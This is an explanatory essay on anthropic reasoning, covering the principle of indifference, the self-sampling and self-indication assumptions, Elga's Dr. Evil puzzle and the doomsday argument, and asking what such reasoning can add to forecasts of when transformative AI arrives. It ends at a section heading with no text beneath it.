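# The principle of indifference and self-locating information in anthropic reasoning about AI timelines

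## The basic ideas of anthropic reasoning and AI forecasting

Anthropic reasoning is the part of probability and philosophy that deals with evidence about oneself, such as the fact that one exists, is human, or lives in this century. This evidence can mislead because of observation selection effects, the biases that arise when only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. For example, people who died childless have no descendants, so nobody will find one among their direct ancestors, however common childlessness used to be.

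Much of the early work on anthropic reasoning concerned cosmology and the survival of humanity. Several writers have since applied the same reasoning to artificial intelligence. They treat a person alive now as a random draw from all the people, moments, or years there will ever be, and from this they infer something about whether and when transformative AI will arrive, or what will come after it. Transformative AI means AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The related term AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. These arguments are appealing because they seem to require no knowledge of chips or algorithms. Whether they are useful depends on a few principles, the oldest of which long predates computers.

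### The principle of indifference

The principle of indifference is the rule that possibilities get equal probability when nothing favours one over another. For example, someone who knows only that a die has six faces would give each face a probability of one sixth.

The principle of indifference can give different answers from the same information, depending on how the possibilities are described. Suppose you know only that a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 metre long. (The philosopher Bas van Fraassen made a version of this example famous.) How likely is it that the next cube has a side shorter than half a metre? If you spread your probability evenly over the lengths, the answer is 1/2. But the cubes also have volumes between 0 and 1 cubic metre, and you know as little about the volumes as about the sides. A half-metre cube has a volume of 1/8 of a cubic metre, so if you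 spread your probability evenly over the volumes, the answer is 1/8. If you spread it evenly over the area of a face, the answer is 1/4.

An even spread of probability over a cube's side length is an uneven spread over its volume, so it is impossible to be neutral about both. If the side is equally likely to be any length between 0 and 1 metre, small volumes are far more likely than large ones, because half the probability falls on sides under half a metre, and all of those cubes have volumes in the bottom eighth of the range.

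The principle of indifference looks safer for asking which of a thousand people you are than for asking how far through some stretch of history you are, because people, unlike lengths, come in whole units. For example, someone estimating what fraction of all AI research has already happened could count years, researchers, or computing power. Research has grown enormously over the decades, so each count puts the present at a different point.

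### Where you are, as opposed to what there is

Self-locating information is information about who, where or when one is, as opposed to what the world as a whole is like. A traveller with a perfect map lacks it if she doesn't know where on the map she is. *A Stranger Priority?* (Carlsmith, 2022), an Oxford doctoral thesis, describes anthropic reasoning as the attempt to assign probabilities to hypotheses about the world and about one's place in it at once, especially when the possible worlds contain different numbers of people.

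The second kind cannot be avoided by translating it into the first, so that "I am a girl" becomes "at least one girl exists". An introductory essay, *What does a 1950s maths problem mean for the future of humanity?*, shows why with an imaginary universe of just two rooms. God flips a fair coin for each room and puts a girl or a boy in it accordingly. You wake up in one of the rooms and notice that you are a girl. How likely is it that the other person is a girl too?

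There were four equally likely combinations, and "at least one girl exists" rules out only the one with two boys, so the probability of two girls is 1/3. You then pull back a curtain and see your room number. If it is 1, only girl–girl and girl–boy remain, so the probability is 1/2. If it is 2, the probability is also 1/2. So you knew before opening the curtain that you would end up at 1/2 whatever you saw, yet your probability was 1/3. The translation into "at least one girl exists" omits the fact that you are the girl in question.

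### The coin toss

There are two competing rules for reasoning about that kind of fact. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) introduce them in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* with another coin example. God tosses a coin once and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is in a separate room, the rooms are numbered from 1, and nobody can see or talk to anyone else. You know all of this, and then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely should you think it is that the coin landed heads?

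The first rule, the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), is to reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class who actually exist. This class might be all humans or all intelligent beings. Bostrom has also developed a version in which its members are observer-moments, which are brief stretches of one observer's experience.

Let the class be everyone God creates. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely, because everyone in the class is in your position whichever way the coin fell: in a room, with no idea of its number. Then comes the discovery. If the coin fell heads, all ten people are in the first ten rooms, so the chance of finding yourself there was 1. If it fell tails, only ten of the thousand are, so the chance was 1/100. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence,

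P(heads | first ten rooms) = (1/2 × 1) ÷ (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/100) = 100/101

or about 99 per cent.

Now suppose the class contains only people who have discovered that they are in the first ten rooms. There are ten such people whether the coin fell heads or tails, and every one of them sees exactly what you see. The discovery was certain either way, so it favours neither result, and the probability of heads stays at 1/2. Shulman and Bostrom mention this only in a footnote, but it matters a great deal because narrowing the class has removed a near-certainty without any change to the coin or the rooms.

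The second rule is the Self-Indication Assumption, or SIA: given that you exist, favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to their number. Writers normally combine it with SSA and use "SIA" for the pair. In practice it works like this. Give each possible world its ordinary probability. Multiply that by the number of observers in it whose situation you could not tell apart from your own. Rescale so that everything adds up to 1, and split each world's share equally among those observers. (The last step is the principle of indifference again. The philosopher Adam Elga defends a restricted form of it, for duplicates who cannot tell which one they are.)

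Before you know your room number, heads has a weight of 1/2 × 10 = 5 and tails a weight of 1/2 × 1,000 = 500, so tails is 100 times as likely as heads. Equivalently, SIA gives the same probability to each of the 1,010 positions you might occupy, ten under heads and a thousand under tails. When you learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, you can rule out 990 of the tails positions. Ten positions remain under each outcome, so heads and tails are now equally likely.

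So with the broad class, learning your room number produces the same hundredfold shift towards heads under both rules, but the rules differ on how likely you should have thought heads was beforehand. If you replace the room number with a person's place in the order of human births, the SSA calculation becomes the doomsday argument, which concludes that humanity will probably die out sooner than we would otherwise think. Bostrom derives it in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his 2002 book *Anthropic Bias*.

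### The price of each assumption

The standard complaint about SSA is that the reference class is arbitrary. In the two-room universe, when the coins decided between a girl and a boy, SSA put the probability of two girls at 1/2, because you were more likely to find yourself a girl if both people were girls. If the coins decide between a girl and a rock, the probability is 1/3, because you could never have been a rock, so you were certain to be a girl. If the alternative is a chimpanzee or a jellyfish, the chance that there is a girl next door depends on whether that animal counts as an observer, which is strange.

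Later in *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom replies that choosing a class is like choosing the probabilities one starts with before seeing any evidence. There is room for judgement, but some choices are plainly bad. The narrowest class, for example, contains only people with exactly your evidence. In a big enough universe, someone will have any given experience, if only by hallucination. Two theories of a very big universe would then both guarantee that somebody has your evidence, and everyone in the class would have it on either theory, so no observation could favour one theory over the other. Cosmologists do learn things from telescopes, so that class must be too narrow. The reply is good, but it doesn't settle the choice among the intermediate classes. That is the choice in dispute in arguments about AI, where one question is whether to count only humans or future machines as well.

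SIA avoids the problem. Suppose your friend Bob defines "observer" more broadly than you do, and so counts twice as many observers in some possible world. Under SIA, he doubles that world's weight. But a random observer in that world is now half as likely to be the one who sees what you see, so the two changes cancel and Bob agrees with you. The answer is 1/2 whether you count boys, rocks or jellyfish as observers.

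Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment illustrates a problem with the self-indication assumption (SIA). Physicists are choosing between two theories of the universe that the evidence supports equally well, but the second implies a trillion times as many observers as the first. They are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because our existence already makes the second theory a trillion times more likely. Even if they ran the experiment and the result favoured the first theory by a million to one, the philosopher would still favour the second by a million to one. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that anyone who follows SIA and gives any positive probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us must end up certain that we live in such a world.

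Carlsmith still thinks SIA is the better view, and that we should consider simply accepting this result. Repeating the coin toss gives some support for doing so. If God tossed the coin many times, about 100 in every 101 people created would live in a tails world, so people who bet on tails before seeing their room number would nearly always win. The philosopher is making the same bet with bigger numbers. But the comparison is shaky because coins can be tossed repeatedly, whereas for all anyone knows there is one universe with one set of laws, and no chance process picked between the two theories.

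This dispute is unresolved, and Shulman and Bostrom recommend considering the results of both rules in the meantime. That seems sensible, and it means giving less weight to an anthropic argument that works under only one of them.

### How forecasters put a date on AI

Ordinary AI forecasting doesn't use anthropic reasoning. Its simplest method is to extend a trend. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks the length of the software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest task at which a model succeeded 80 per cent of the time rose from about an hour and a half in late April 2026 to a little over three hours by 8 May.

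A second method is to ask people. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events). It surveyed them in April and May and published the answers in June.

The third is to build a model of what drives progress. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published one along with a simplified version. It concerns the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group, estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speedup minus one) was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a twentyfold speedup. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about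 21 months, giving a date of spring 2028. The full model adds the growth of computing power and the effect of AI on the speed of AI research.

Three months later the group moved its dates forward. METR had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, revised their forecasts in response. Other forecasters rely on their own judgement of the same sort of evidence, as the blogger Scott Alexander does in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. Each of these forecasts has its own milestone:

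| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute (expert panel) | AI on the market that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
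| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human ones without AI | Likely in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% by the end of 2027 |

The superforecasters on the panel gave a median of 2047, close to the experts' 2050. Both years assume that AGI arrives this century. The experts gave that an 80 per cent chance, which puts their chance of AGI by 2050 at roughly 40 per cent, so the year by which they gave it even odds is somewhat later. Strictly, the question was also about when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists.

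Differences in wording explain some of the spread in the table, but far from all of it. An AI that matches top experts at nearly everything would meet most of the panel's definition, perhaps all of it if it were cheap enough and available to buy. Yet Lifland and colleagues think such an AI could well exist by the end of 2027, while the panel's experts gave it only a one-in-four chance of arriving by 2039, even assuming it arrives at all.

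Recent progress has been closer to the faster forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated it most, experts also underestimated it, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd's most striking example is a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one of the prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. The panel also answered before METR published its estimate. Since then some prominent commentators have shortened their timelines. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, for example, now expects superintelligence by 2030,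 according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

Still, the good record covers only 18 months, not decades, and the very short forecasts depend on a step that the new evidence does not address. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's finding concerns only the automation of AI research. People who expect slow progress have usually granted that AI might automate AI research. They doubt the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, because they think AI will run short of things like data from fields outside computing. Tadepalli argues that METR's estimate gives people who already held this view no reason to change their minds.

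### Two questions for any anthropic forecast

Debates about AI in these terms rely on evidence about AI itself. An anthropic argument uses a different kind of evidence, and two questions help to decide what it can add.

The first question is whether the reasoner's knowledge of their own position removes the reason for treating all positions as equally likely. In the coin toss, your only evidence is a room number. A forecaster in 2026 knows the date, knows roughly how many people have lived, and can look up how long a software task the latest model can finish. This evidence may screen off the anthropic evidence, which means that once you have it, the anthropic evidence changes nothing. If you open your door and see a corridor with a thousand rooms, you know that the coin fell tails, and the 7 on your door tells you nothing more about the coin. If you only glimpse what might be a long corridor,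 your room number is still relevant, and you have to weigh it against what you saw.

The second question is whether the result implies a date. On its own it does not, because the coin toss is about how many people there are, and you could be 99 per cent sure of heads without learning anything about when something will happen. To get from "there will not be many more people" to a year, you need to know how fast people are being born. To forecast AI from it, you also need a reason to think that AI, rather than a pandemic or an asteroid, will end the births.

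## Duplicates who cannot tell which one they are

The argument for treating positions as equally likely is strongest when the people in them have exactly the same evidence. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga (2004) uses a story about a supervillain on the moon to defend indifference in this situation.

Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable battlestation when he gets a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies. The Force has made a duplicate of him and put it in a replica of the battlestation, where it has the same experiences as Dr. Evil at every moment, including reading this message. Unless the duplicate surrenders in the next ten minutes, the Force will torture it. Should Dr. Evil surrender?

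Dr. Evil clearly remembers being Dr. Evil, but he knows the duplicate has the same memories, so his memories don't show that he is safe. Elga concludes that he should think he is equally likely to be Dr. Evil or the duplicate, and that he should surrender.

Elga's general principle is that "similar centered worlds deserve equal credence". Credence is degree of belief. A centered world is a complete description of a possible world plus a pointer to one person at one time, so it includes who and when you are. Two centered worlds are similar if they meet both of these conditions:

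- They belong to the same possible world, so they differ at most in who you are and what time it is.
- The people they point to are in subjectively indistinguishable states, with the same apparent memories and with experiences that feel just the same.

Elga points out that the principle would be absurd without the same-world condition. Some possible world contains a brain in a vat with exactly your experiences, and you would have to think that world as likely as the one you believe you live in. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) makes a similar point about the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Experimenters toss a fair coin while Beauty sleeps. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and make her forget the first waking before the second. Elga's principle makes the two tails wakings equally likely. It doesn't justify giving all three wakings a probability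 of 1/3 just because they feel alike, since the heads waking belongs to a different possible world.

To see what the other condition does, suppose that a machine makes nine duplicates of a woman overnight and all ten people wake up in identical rooms. Each should give a probability of 1/10 to being the original. Now suppose the original has a scar on her shoulder that the machine cannot copy, and everyone knows this. The one who finds a scar should raise her probability to 1, and the nine who find none should lower theirs to 0. Indifference applies only among people whom the evidence does not distinguish, so if the machine had copied the scar onto four of the duplicates, anyone who found one should move to 1/5 instead.

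Elga admits some discomfort with where his principle leads. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by installing, say, 300 brains in vats, all in his own mental state and all due for torture if they surrender. With 302 candidates for who he is, he should be almost certain that he is one of the brains, so he should hold out. The Force could respond with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions, until the fate of the Earth depended on who had built more.

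### Can Elga prove it?

Elga doesn't rest his case on the lack of any reason to favour one duplicate. He tries to derive the equal odds. Researchers duplicate a man called Al in his sleep, and both men wake up in indistinguishable states. While they sleep, the researchers also toss a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads. The coin has no effect on the duplication, so adding it shouldn't change how likely Al thinks it is that he is Al. Elga then makes three claims about Al when he wakes:

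- His credence in heads should be 10 per cent.
- It should still be 10 per cent if he learns that he is Al.
- It should still be 10 per cent if he learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

If learning that he is Al leaves the probability of heads at 10 per cent, then "tails and Al" must be nine times as likely as "heads and Al". By the last claim, "tails and duplicate" is also nine times as likely as "heads and Al". So the two tails possibilities are equally likely, and since they add up to 90 per cent, each gets 45. "Heads and Al" gets a ninth of that, which is 5 per cent, and "heads and duplicate" gets the remaining 5. Adding the two possibilities in which he is Al, 45 and 5, gives a 50 per cent probability that he is Al.

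The last claim is the controversial one, and Elga defends it with another story. This time the researchers let only Al wake up if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate if it lands tails. The other man stays in a coma. Whoever wakes up knows he is in the situation the last claim describes. Elga argues that he has neither gained nor lost any information about the coin, so his credence in heads should stay at 10 per cent. Elga rejects the objection that he should trust his memories of being Al and infer that the coin landed heads. If he reasoned that way, he would announce with relief that he had made it, and nine times out of ten he would be the duplicate.

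Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, object that this is circular. Al has lost information, because he used to know that he was Al. He has also learned that who he is now depends on how the coin fell. Let p be the credence he would give to being Al if both men woke up. Then, in the coma story,

P(heads) = 0.1p ÷ (0.1p + 0.9(1 − p))

This comes to 10 per cent if p is 1/2, as Elga says, but 50 per cent if p is 0.9. So the probability of heads stays at 10 per cent only if Al already thinks he is equally likely to be either man, and that equal likelihood is what Elga set out to prove.

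The objection seems right to me as a matter of algebra, but it does limited damage.

The same three writers accept Elga's principle as a reasonable default when nothing favours one candidate over another, and agree that Dr. Evil should surrender. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) likewise notes that the laws of probability don't imply the principle, so any defence of it must rest on assumptions that merely seem plausible.

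### Not knowing and equal odds

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, rejects even the default. He distinguishes risk from uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk. She doesn't know where the ball will land, but she has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability. Whether there will be a nuclear attack on an American city this century is uncertain, and nobody can give it a precise probability. Weatherson thinks Dr. Evil faces the same kind of uncertainty about who he is, and that ignorance can't provide the precise guide to action that indifference tries to draw from it.

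Weatherson can still treat the two candidates alike without giving each a probability of one half. He represents an uncertain belief by a range of probabilities, so Dr. Evil might assign the same range, 0.2 to 0.8, to being the original and to being the duplicate.

He uses a horse race to explain what goes wrong in the coma story. Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back. Jane knows this, so she assigns a probability of 1/6 to a roll of 2, but she knows nothing about the horses. Then she hears a party next door and realises that Mack has won. She now knows that he rolled a 2 if and only if horse 2 won, so her belief about the die becomes as vague as her belief about the horse. In the same way, Al's precise 10 per cent probability for heads becomes vague once heads would mean that he is Al.

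Builes (2024) gives the best reply in *Center Indifference and Skepticism*, asking why Dr. Evil should choose the range 0.2 to 0.8 rather than 0.3 to 0.7. The least arbitrary choice is the whole range from 0 to 1. But on the standard way of comparing such ranges, someone in one of two identical rooms would then be no more confident that 2 + 2 = 4 than that she is in the first room. The full range also makes the number of duplicates irrelevant, which is hard to accept, since a person with a million duplicates would then have the same attitude to being the original as a person with one. Weatherson's distinction matters more when the candidates differ in many ways and the equal odds are much less obvious.

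Weatherson also shows that indifference causes a problem when there are infinitely many duplicates. Each must get the same credence, which can only be zero, but the credences are supposed to add up to 1. Builes answers that one can restrict the principle to worlds with finitely many candidates.

That restriction may not be enough. In another of Weatherson's cases, Dr. Evil rolls a die and tortures his prisoner if it lands on 6. Otherwise he makes two duplicates and rolls once for the pair, then makes four more and rolls for them, then eight, and so on until a 6 comes up and he tortures that batch. The last batch always outnumbers all the earlier ones combined. So however many people there turn out to be, he tortures more than half of them, and a prisoner who thinks he is equally likely to be any of them should think his own torture more likely than not. Yet the roll that decides his fate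 has only a one-in-six chance of landing on 6. Weatherson traces the conflict to the possibility, which has probability zero, that a 6 never comes up.

### Is there anything to be right about?

Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, objects more radically that no way of dividing credence between duplicates is rationally required. She calls their uncertainty pure self-locating uncertainty and contrasts it with waking up without an alarm and wondering what time it is. Some process in your body determined when you woke, and your probabilities can reflect that process, but no process put you in Dr. Evil's body rather than the duplicate's. There are two men with the same experiences, and no further physical fact about which of them is you.

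Adlam thinks equal odds seem natural for duplicates because we carry the habit over from things like dice. But we give the faces of a die equal odds because of how people make and throw dice, and we would stop if we learned that the die was weighted. No similar process picks which duplicate you are, so nothing shows that we should give each duplicate equal odds rather than, say, odds in proportion to its mass.

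Adlam illustrates this with five copies of a person. Experimenters number them 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and for a year feed each copy in proportion to her number. Each copy wakes up and bets on what her number is. They think alike, so they all make the same bet. If they want as many winners as possible, they should bet on 1. If they care about copies in proportion to body mass, and the copy numbered 10 has more than twice the mass of a copy numbered 1, they should bet on 10. Adlam concludes that the "probabilities" only reflect how much the copies care about one another, which rationality doesn't determine.

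Builes, by contrast, argues for equal odds. Suppose you and your duplicate know that only the person in the second room will be tortured, and you are confident that you are in the first. Your duplicate has the same evidence and is just as confident of being in the first room, so each of you thinks the other will be tortured. Giving the two rooms equal odds avoids this strange disagreement. Adlam replies that the disagreement is a problem only if there is one correct answer to disagree about.

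Adlam discusses a harder case for her view. If you know that nobody in your state of mind is a simulation, you can be certain that you aren't one. If you know that exactly one in a thousand is, it seems you should still be nearly certain, but Adlam disagrees. On her view, the certainty in the first case comes from knowing that your experiences are incompatible with being a simulation, and a single simulated copy makes that false. This is consistent, but it means that someone who was sure of being the one simulation in a thousand would be making no mistake, which is hard to accept. The moderate position of Azhar and colleagues looks better: equal odds are a sensible default for duplicates who have to make a decision, though nobody has shown that equal odds are rationally required.

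Adlam lists the doomsday argument among the uses of pure self-locating credences that her view undermines. But she defines pure self-locating uncertainty as arising only between people in identical states of mind, and people born in different centuries are not in identical states. They are more like drivers in different lanes of a traffic jam, who each reached their position through a causal history, and Adlam does not object to assigning probabilities in such cases. Her argument therefore does not directly apply to reasoning about people in other centuries.

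In 2026, an online dispute arose over whether self-locating evidence needs its own category. Suppose you know that there is one copy of you in Lima and another in Oslo. Critics of the category say that this is ordinary probability, with two outcomes and no reason to favour either, so the chance that you are in Oslo is 1/2. Its defenders reply that you already know what the world contains and still don't know which copy you are.

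Both sides say 1/2, so much of their disagreement is about labels. But the critics also want to define the probability as the share of repeated trials in which you are in Oslo. Every trial puts one copy in each city, so you can't count the trials in which *you* are in Oslo without first deciding how to treat the copies. The critics make a stronger point when they warn that sound reasoning about two copies doesn't justify everything else that people call self-locating evidence.

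### From duplicates to everyone else

Someone who knows that it is 2026, that she is human, and roughly what computers can do has different evidence from any Roman, anyone in the year 3000, and any AI. Elga's principle therefore doesn't apply to those positions, and treating her as a random draw from all of human history requires a wider principle. A perfect simulation of her would share her evidence, but arguments about AI timelines don't usually depend on such simulations.

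*Self-locating priors, primary intensions, and cosmological measures* describes a wide principle of indifference. If a hypothesis implies that some percentage of all observers have a property, then that percentage is your probability of having the property, given that hypothesis and before you consider any other evidence. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is also a wide principle whenever its reference class includes people whose evidence differs from yours.

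The narrow principle can't be extended to the wide one in small steps. Weatherson imagines a thousand copies of a student called Dakota in rooms whose colours go round the colour wheel so gradually that nobody could tell any room from the next. If Dakota should always give neighbouring rooms equal credence, she should give all thousand rooms equal credence. But she can see that her walls are green, so she knows she isn't in a red room. Weatherson suggests counting two rooms as alike only if they are indistinguishable from exactly the same other rooms. The principle then no longer applies even to neighbouring rooms.

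Elga also applies his principle to a man who wakes twice in one night and can't tell whether it is 1:00 or 2:00. Builes thinks that whether indifference applies across times depends on the nature of time. If past, present and future are equally real, duplicates at different times belong to the same world and deserve equal credence. If only the present exists, they don't belong to the same world, and his principle doesn't constrain how to divide credence between them. A forecaster who relies on indifference across the centuries may therefore be assuming that past, present and future are equally real.

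Bostrom wanted a wide principle because he thought the narrowest reference class would stop us learning anything about a very big universe. Adlam answers that most scientific predictions are conditional. They give the probability that a system in one state now will be in another state later. We can calculate that probability from a theory without counting how many similar systems exist elsewhere. AI forecasts usually have this form too, since they start from what AI can do now and predict what will follow.

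### Imagining that you have forgotten

People usually defend the wide principle by imagining that they don't know when they were born. They spread their probability evenly over all the people they might be, then update as if they had just learned their position.

It isn't enough to object that you have never really forgotten what century it is. A detective who has always known that the suspect is left-handed can still ask how well each theory predicts it. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, reason this way about Alice, a Welsh woman who has spent her life in a cell and has no idea how many people live in Wales or the United States. She starts by treating every value for Wales's share of their combined population as equally likely. The fact that she is Welsh raises her probability that Wales is the bigger country from 1/2 to 3/4. Alice doesn't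 have to pretend that she once forgot she was Welsh. (She is badly wrong, of course, and anyone who had seen a census would ignore this evidence.)

Brewer and colleagues find it "somewhat strange" to imagine not knowing your own memories. They suggest instead imagining a professor who is writing a program to analyse its user's memories and can't predict which observer the user will be. This moves the ignorance to someone else, but it is still imaginary, because a real professor in 2026 would know that the user wasn't going to be an ancient Roman.

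A stronger defence uses the coin toss in which God creates ten people or a thousand. Suppose all the rooms are dark for the first five minutes. During that time everyone in the same world is in the same state of mind, so even the narrow principle makes their positions equally likely. Then the lights come on, and you see that you are in one of the first ten rooms. If the darkness is shortened to thirty seconds, then to one second, then to nothing, it seems implausible that removing the last second would make all the difference. Elga also uses a shrinking delay to support his coma story.

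This is a good reason to take imagined forgetting seriously, but a limited one. The narrow principle determines how to divide your credence among the rooms once you know how the coin fell, but not how likely heads was while you were in the dark. SSA and SIA differ on that, so even people who really had been in the dark could disagree about the coin.

The dark rooms also differ from real life in that nobody in them knows which person they are. If you alone lost your memory, you would share your state of mind with other people with amnesia, while nearly everyone else in history would still know roughly when they lived. The narrow principle would cover all of them only if everyone who will ever live lost their memory too.

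The wording of a hypothesis can also bring back the information about your location that you were supposed to forget. The physicist Sean Carroll imagines two theories that differ only over whether ten trillion intelligent lizards live near the star Tau Ceti. The wide principle seems to imply that the lizards probably don't exist, because if they did, you would probably be one. *Self-locating priors* replies that we identify Tau Ceti by its relation to ourselves, so the theory already places the lizards somewhere else and gives you no reason to expect to be one. The same goes for the hypothesis that trillions of people will live a thousand years from now, since "from now" already rules out your being one of them. An anthropic argument has to start from something like the total number of people who will ever live, which leaves open which of them you are.

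You also have to decide how much to forget. If you forget the date but remember using a chatbot, you still know roughly when you live. To be unsure whether you are a Roman, you have to forget almost everything you know about technology. If you also forget that you are human, the candidates may include aliens or machines. Deciding how much to forget is again a choice of reference class. Brewer and colleagues argue that this choice doesn't affect the important conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question, but so far they have given only intuitive arguments and left the formal theory for later.

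Someone who sets aside evidence must eventually take all of it into account again. If she adds back only her birth rank, she leaves out most of her evidence.

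## The doomsday argument from birth rank

The doomsday argument adds back only birth rank, and its conclusion is that humanity will probably end sooner than the ordinary evidence suggests. The physicist Brandon Carter presented the argument in a lecture in 1983, and the philosopher John Leslie published the first clear account of it in 1989. The astrophysicist Richard Gott independently found a simpler version.

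If humans settle the galaxy, Leslie argues, you may be among the first 0.00001 per cent of all humans. If humanity is about to die out, your position is fairly ordinary, because the population has grown so much that a large share of everyone who has ever lived is alive now. Leslie put that share at up to 30 per cent, but on current figures it is about 7 per cent. With no evidence to the contrary, Leslie thinks you should prefer the hypothesis that makes your position ordinary.

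### The calculation

Let N be the number of humans who will ever be born, and r your birth rank. SSA, with all humans as the reference class, makes you equally likely to be any of them, so

P(your rank is r | N) = 1/N, provided that N is at least r

and the probability is 0 if N is smaller than r. To update, you divide the probability of each possible total by the total itself, then rescale so that everything adds up to 1. If one total is a thousand times as large as another, it loses ground to the smaller one by a factor of a thousand.

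The philosopher Andreas Mogensen works through a simplified example in *Doomsday rings twice*. Suppose that only two totals are possible: 100 billion people if humanity dies out in the next few centuries, and 100 trillion if it survives them. Your birth rank is about 60 billion. Before taking it into account, you think the larger total is 19 times as likely as the smaller, which gives the smaller one 5 per cent. Then

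odds of the larger total = 19 × (1/100 trillion) ÷ (1/100 billion) = 0.019

so the probability of the smaller total jumps from 5 per cent to about 98 per cent.

The smaller total is already out of date. *The Noonday Argument* (Lacki 2021) cites a demographers' estimate of 109 billion births so far. The LessWrong forum post *The Doomsday Argument is Reasonable and Mostly Points to Longevity* uses a more recent figure of 118 billion, based on work by the Population Reference Bureau. The example still works because only the ratio of the two totals matters. Replacing them with 200 billion and 200 trillion still gives 98 per cent.

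Leslie emphasises that the argument shifts probabilities but does not prove that the end is near. If you had thought the larger total a million times as likely as the smaller, you would still think it a thousand times as likely after the update. Leslie also hoped that people who accepted the argument would work harder to prevent disasters, and that effort would be a reason to raise the probability of a long future.

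### Three futures with and without AI

To apply the argument to AI, suppose you think three futures are equally likely. In one, transformative AI arrives soon and human births end at 200 billion. In another, AI also arrives soon, but humanity expands into space and total births reach 200 trillion. In the last, AI never arrives, and 400 billion people live before humanity ends for some other reason. The table gives the probabilities after you update on your birth rank, first under SSA, then under SSA with a larger population in the future without AI, and finally with the original populations and SIA added.

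| Future | Total births | Before | SSA | SSA, if the no-AI total is 2 trillion | SSA and SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI soon, births end | 200 billion | 33.3% | 66.6% | 90.8% | 33.3% |
| AI soon, expansion | 200 trillion | 33.3% | 0.07% | 0.09% | 33.3% |
| No AI | 400 billion | 33.3% | 33.3% | 9.1% | 33.3% |

With the original totals, the update leaves the probability that AI arrives soon at two thirds. It changes your opinion of what AI will lead to, because the probability of expansion falls from one in three to about one in 1,500.

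Even the two thirds is a coincidence. Once expansion is effectively ruled out, the odds of AI soon against no AI are roughly the total number of people who would ever live without AI, divided by 200 billion. With a total of 400 billion, the odds are 2 to 1, which gives the same two thirds you started with. The probability of AI soon rises to about 91 per cent if you think a world without AI would have 2 trillion people in total, and falls to 43 per cent if you think a war or a pandemic would end it at 150 billion. Any AI forecast drawn from this argument therefore comes from a prior assumption about population.

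The argument is even less useful for estimating dates. Suppose that births stop on the day AI arrives. About 132 million people are born each year, so an arrival in 2040 instead of 2030 would add about 1.3 billion births to a total of roughly 119 billion. SSA would favour the earlier date by about 1 per cent. It also cannot distinguish a one-month takeoff from a twenty-year one if 200 billion people will have lived by the end in both cases, because the likelihood of your birth rank is one in 200 billion either way.

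These figures count only humans. If machine minds also belong to the reference class, the future in which human births end could have the largest population of all, and the argument would count against that future. Leslie thought this would matter little for the next few centuries, because he saw little chance that anyone would build machines in that time that people would want to call human. In *The Doomsday Argument* (2002), Bostrom replied that many people who had thought seriously about the question expected machines with human-level thought by the middle of this century.

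Leslie also suggested that you may choose the reference class to suit your question, so if you care about the future of two-armed humans, you can count only those. Bostrom shows that this leads to contradictions. Suppose you are sure that people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA will die out exactly when humanity does, and you think there is a 25 per cent chance that this will happen by 2100. The doomsday argument will then give you different probabilities for the same event depending on whether you count all humans or only the people who know about Crick and Watson.

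For similar reasons, Bostrom thinks "doom will probably strike soon" misstates the conclusion. Even if the reasoning is sound, the population might shrink and then last for a very long time, or humans might become posthumans who belong to a different reference class. Someone who expects AI to transform people without killing them could therefore accept the argument.

### Cancelling the shift with SIA

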